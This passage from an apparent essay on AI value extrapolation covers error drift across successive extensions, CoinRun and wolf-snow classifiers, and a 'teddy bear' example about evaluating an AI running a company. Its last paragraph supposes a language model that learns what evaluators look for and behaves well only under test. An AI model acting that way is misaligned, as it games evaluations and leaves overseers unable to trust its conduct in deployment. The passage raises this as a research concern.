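If the error starts at zero and each step adds ε = 0.01, the total after 50 steps is 0.5 when earlier errors don't grow (g = 0). It is about 11.6 when each step also enlarges the earlier error by 10% (g = 0.1). A value could drift in the same way through a series of extensions that are each acceptable on their own.

Mathematicians can bound the global error because the equation they are solving has a correct solution, even if nobody can write it down. When people have no settled view, there may be no correct extension to measure the error against.

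Tests are easier to design for cases that are new to the AI but not to people. CoinRun was such a case, since everyone knew the agent should get the coin. Armstrong warns that a good score can be misleading even in these cases. Some classifiers learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background. A large image model might pass a test based on such pictures because it has seen enough wolves without snow, and then the test would contain nothing new to it. He wants benchmarks that restrict what information and methods a system can use, but a restricted system may not resemble the ones people deploy.

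In the teddy bear case, evaluators would have no right answer to compare with the AI's. They could still check whether it noticed that the question was new, told the shareholders about the brain tissue and asked before it acted. But a language model that had learned what evaluators look for could do all of that in a test, and they couldn't tell from its answers whether it would do the same while running the company.
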